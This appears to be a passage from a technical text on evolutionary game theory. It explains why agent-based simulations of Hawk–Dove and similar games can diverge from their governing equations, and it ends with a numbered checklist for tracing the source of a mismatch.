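which is positive whenever anybody uses B. Under imitation, B spreads only if more than a third of the population uses it at the start. From 80 per cent A, one rule therefore leads almost certainly to a population of A-users and the other to a population of B-users. The experienced-payoff rule leads to the better outcome here, but people on the way to it are often switching to a strategy with a lower expected payoff.

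#### Copying one's own opponent

The result for proportional imitation assumes that an agent compares itself with another whose match was independent of its own. Letting agents copy the opponent they have just played saves a step but violates this assumption. In a match between a hawk and a dove, the hawk earns 2 and the dove 0, so the dove may copy the hawk but the hawk never copies the dove. The equation becomes ẋ = 2x(1 − x), and the population ends up all hawks, each earning −2.

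Veller and Rajpaul (2012), in *Purely competitive evolutionary dynamics for games*, study this kind of competition as a model in its own right. They divide a population into random pairs in every generation, and each pair has two offspring of the same type. If the parents differ, the probability that the offspring take after one of them is that parent's share of the pair's total payoff. The payoff that a type earns against its own type has no effect. Veller and Rajpaul prove that a type which earns more than its opponent in every match against another type takes over the population, even if it is strictly dominated. Their example has these payoffs to the row strategy:

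| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| **2** | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| **3** | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Strategy 2 earns more than strategy 1 against every opponent. But when the two meet, strategy 1 earns 6 and strategy 2 earns 4, so strategy 1 wins 60 per cent of these encounters, and it wins 70 per cent of those with strategy 3. The population ends with everyone using strategy 1 and earning 2, although a user of strategy 2 would earn 4. This model is reasonable for a knockout tournament, where only beating the opponent matters. A program that produces the same result by accident simulates a different game from the one in the payoff table.

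### Playing against oneself

Whether an agent's average payoff includes an imaginary match against itself matters only in a small population, where the effect depends on the rule.

Under the Smith rule, the effect is slight. If each of ten agents includes itself in the average, a dove has an incentive to switch when there are three hawks, and a hawk has an incentive to switch when there are four, so the population alternates between three and four hawks forever. If the agents leave themselves out, none has an incentive to switch at either number.

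The effect on imitation is larger. Suppose twelve agents, five of them hawks, each play against the other eleven. Each hawk faces four hawks and seven doves and earns 6/11. Each dove faces five hawks and six doves and also earns 6/11, so nobody copies anybody. But a hawk that became a dove would still face four hawks and seven doves, and would earn 7/11. The imitators come to rest at five hawks instead of four because a hawk has one fewer hawk among its opponents than a dove does. Comparing an agent's payoff with another agent's is therefore not quite the same as comparing its own payoffs from two strategies. Imitation balances at N/3 + 1 hawks, so the share of hawks exceeds one third by 8 percentage points for twelve agents and by 0.1 for a thousand.

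Veller and Rajpaul mention a preliminary finding that, for some payoffs, simulated populations of about 20 behave qualitatively differently in the long run from populations of about 200. They give no details, and they derive their main results for an infinite population.

### Too many revisions at once

The mean dynamic assumes that few agents revise at the same moment. The outcome can differ if all agents revise together at every step and switch with a probability equal to their gain, or with certainty if the gain exceeds 1. In an all-dove population everyone gains 1 by switching, so all become hawks. They would then gain 2 by switching back, so all become doves again. This cycle repeats for ever, although the Smith dynamic approaches a hawk share of 1/3 from any start. A large population ends up in the same cycle from any starting share of hawks below about 13 per cent.

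Replacing a whole generation at once can also drive a population away from a rest point. Veller and Rajpaul consider a cyclic game in which type 1 beats type 2 in 70 per cent of encounters, type 2 beats type 3 in 60 per cent, and type 3 beats type 1 in 60 per cent. Without mutation, the population spirals away from its mixed rest point until nearly everyone is of one type, then nearly everyone of the next, and so on. Their formula gives a deviation that grows by about 1 per cent per generation near the rest point. If only a tenth of the population were replaced at a time, the deviation would grow by about 0.1 per cent per generation. With continuous replacement it would not grow at all, and the population would circle the rest point on closed loops, as in standard Rock–Paper–Scissors.

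This helps explain another of their findings, that the population settles at the mixed rest point if offspring mutate to another type with a probability above 0.0057. Such rare mutation is enough because it only has to overcome the weak outward push from replacing everyone at once.

Simulations often include mutation to keep strategies from dying out, which shifts the rest point, as it does with the replicator dynamic. If an agent whose clock rings changes strategy at random one time in a hundred, the Smith simulation settles at about 34 per cent hawks instead of 33.3. The comparison is fair only if the equation includes the same mutation term.

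### Agents with mixed strategies

When agents can use mixed strategies, the equations make a firm prediction about the population's average probability of escalating but a weaker one about how much that probability varies between agents.

Hauert (2004), in *Well-mixed populations*, simulated 10,000 individuals, each with its own probability of cooperating, in a Hawk–Dove game where cooperators are the doves. Offspring inherited this probability with a small random change. The population moved from an initial average of 1 per cent cooperation to the mixed equilibrium. Evolution is slow in such models because similar individuals have almost the same payoffs. In the running game, the average takes about 580 time units to halve its distance from 1/3 if individuals' probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.02. Hauert therefore used a rule that amplifies small payoff differences, which does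 not correspond exactly to the replicator dynamic. The simulation is a good check of the rest point, which is the same for any rule that favours the better strategy, but not of the speed.

Adami and colleagues found that letting individuals randomise seems to stabilise an equilibrium in one game. The game has three kinds of bacteria. One carries a toxin and resistance to it, the second only the resistance, and the third neither. Each can invade one of the others, as in Rock–Paper–Scissors. With their payoffs, the mixed equilibrium has shares of about 12, 71 and 17 per cent. Under the replicator dynamic with three fixed types, the population spirals away from this equilibrium. They also simulated 1,024 agents that could each play all three strategies, starting with equal probabilities. The average probabilities moved towards the equilibrium but did not quite reach it.

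The figure shows an average, which can hide large differences between lineages. Discussing another experiment, Adami and colleagues note that averaging end points spread along a line gives a single point in the middle. The result therefore suggests that the equilibrium attracts such populations, but the distance of individual lineages from it would be better evidence.

That other experiment uses a game with a whole line of rest points. Strategy M earns the same as a mixture of C and D in the ratio 5 to 1, so any combination of M with C and D in that ratio is at rest. Populations of 1,024 agents evolved towards this line for 3,000 generations from several starting points. In some populations, each agent had three genes, one for the probability of each strategy. In others, each agent had two genes, and the third probability followed from the other two. The two kinds of population took different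 paths but ended on the same line, so the way a program stores and mutates strategies can change the path without changing the rest points.

#### Solving the equations is a different test

Some published "simulations" solve the equations numerically, without simulating individuals subject to chance. They can reveal mistakes in the mathematics, but not whether the equations describe a finite population.

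Pinasco and colleagues calculated how 1,000 players would change their strategies in a game where one strategy always beats the other. At the start, 300 players never used the winning strategy, and the rest used it with probabilities spread between 0 and 0.3. By time 400, the other 700 always used it and the 300 had not changed, as their theorem predicts. The 300 are stuck because the learning step is zero when a player's probability of using the winning strategy is 0. The final state is a rest point at which 30 per cent of the players could do better. The calculation uses the average effect of all encounters on each player, so it does not test how well the equation approximates random encounters.

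Boccabella and colleagues solved their equation for a Hawk–Dove game with an equilibrium of 0.4722. They started with a smooth distribution of mixed strategies that had exactly this mean, and the numerical method correctly left it unchanged. They report that after they added a small wave to the distribution, the mean returned to 0.4722, as expected, but the population slowly gathered at a single strategy. They take this to confirm their proof that spread-out distributions are unstable.

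The equation does not allow this concentration. It only multiplies the starting shares by exp(cp) and rescales them, as in the earlier example, and c stops changing when the mean reaches the equilibrium. For the added wave, c ends at about 0.04, which changes the distribution by only about 2 per cent at any point. The proof omits a factor α when it simplifies the equation near the rest point. In a Hawk–Dove game α is negative, so with the factor restored, disturbances in the mean decay, whereas the proof predicts that they grow. A distribution with the equilibrium mean therefore stays close to where it was, and any concentration in the plot must come from the numerical method.

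### G-functions and individual animals

Simulations of G-function models often have the same limitation. Deng and Chu (2011), in *Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games*, study groups whose members decide how much to invest in a shared project. They find an ESS where nobody invests if returns are proportional to investment, and one where everyone invests more than half if returns follow an S-shaped curve and are high enough. In a third version, the project succeeds only if investment reaches a threshold. They approximate this rule with a steep curve and again find an ESS, close to the threshold.

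They then introduce a second type with a different investment and solve the G-function equations for both. The first two ESSs survive, but in the threshold game a small group that invests nothing draws the whole population down to zero. These calculations are a useful check of the ESS conditions because they drop the analysis's assumption that traits change more slowly than population shares, although the predictions and the test both rely on the G-function equations.

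In an individual-based simulation, every animal has its own trait, and births and deaths happen at random. In the feeding example, an animal with effort v could give birth at rate v(1 − v − u), where u is the average effort, and die at rate x/900, where x is the number of animals. Offspring inherit the parent's effort with a small random change. Under the standard approximation for small deviations, population size fluctuates around the predicted 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and average effort fluctuates around 1/3 with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

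The equations contain only the difference between the birth and death rates, but the fluctuations in population size also depend on their sum. If we add 1 to both rates, the equations stay the same, while the standard deviation of the population size rises from 10 to about 32. A population of 100 would then probably die out fairly soon. A modeller who wants to test a G-function against simulated individuals has to choose the birth and death rates separately, because the G-function does not specify them.

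The trait equation also needs a value for k, the variance of the trait. In the simulation this variance results from mutation and selection, so the modeller has to measure it. Adaptive dynamics also assumes that mutants appear one at a time, which may be wrong for the simulation. According to Adami and colleagues, this assumption requires 2Nμ to be far below 1/ln(Ns/2), where N is the population size, μ the rate of beneficial mutations and s their average advantage. For a typical simulation with 1,000 agents, they estimate that 2Nμ is 200 and 1/ln(Ns/2) is about 0.25, so many mutants compete at the same time.

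### Finding the source of a mismatch

A simulation and an equation may disagree because of an error in the code, a limit of the approximation or a property of the theory. These checks distinguish the three causes and include numbers for the Smith protocol on the Hawk–Dove game.

1. **Hold the population fixed.** Keep 1,000 agents at 20 per cent hawks and let 100,000 randomly chosen agents decide without carrying out their decisions. About 16,000 should want to switch, give or take 100 or so, and all of them should be doves. A different number means that the code has an error or that the equation belongs to another protocol. Population size, running time and step size have almost no influence on this test.
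2. **Compare the time scales.** If the simulated curve has the right shape but is stretched or compressed, the code converts revisions into time incorrectly.
3. **Let one agent revise at a time.** If this removes a cycle or an overshoot, the steps were too large for the approximation.
4. **Make the population 100 times as large.** Random deviations should become about ten times smaller, and an error from matches against oneself about 100 times smaller. A gap that stays the same has another cause.
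5. **Switch off mutation**, or add it to the equation.
6. **Give agents expected payoffs instead of results from single matches.** If the rest point moves from 0.427 to 1/3, the code was correct but the equation described people with better information.
7. **Look at when the disagreement starts.** If a run follows the curve for a long time and then leaves it, check whether a strategy has died out or the run has passed near an unstable rest point. The theorem covers a fixed period, so this need not be an error.
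8. **Check the rest point for profitable switches.** If large populations follow the mean dynamic closely but settle where some agents could still do better, the code and the approximation are both sound. The protocol itself does not lead to Nash equilibrium in this game.
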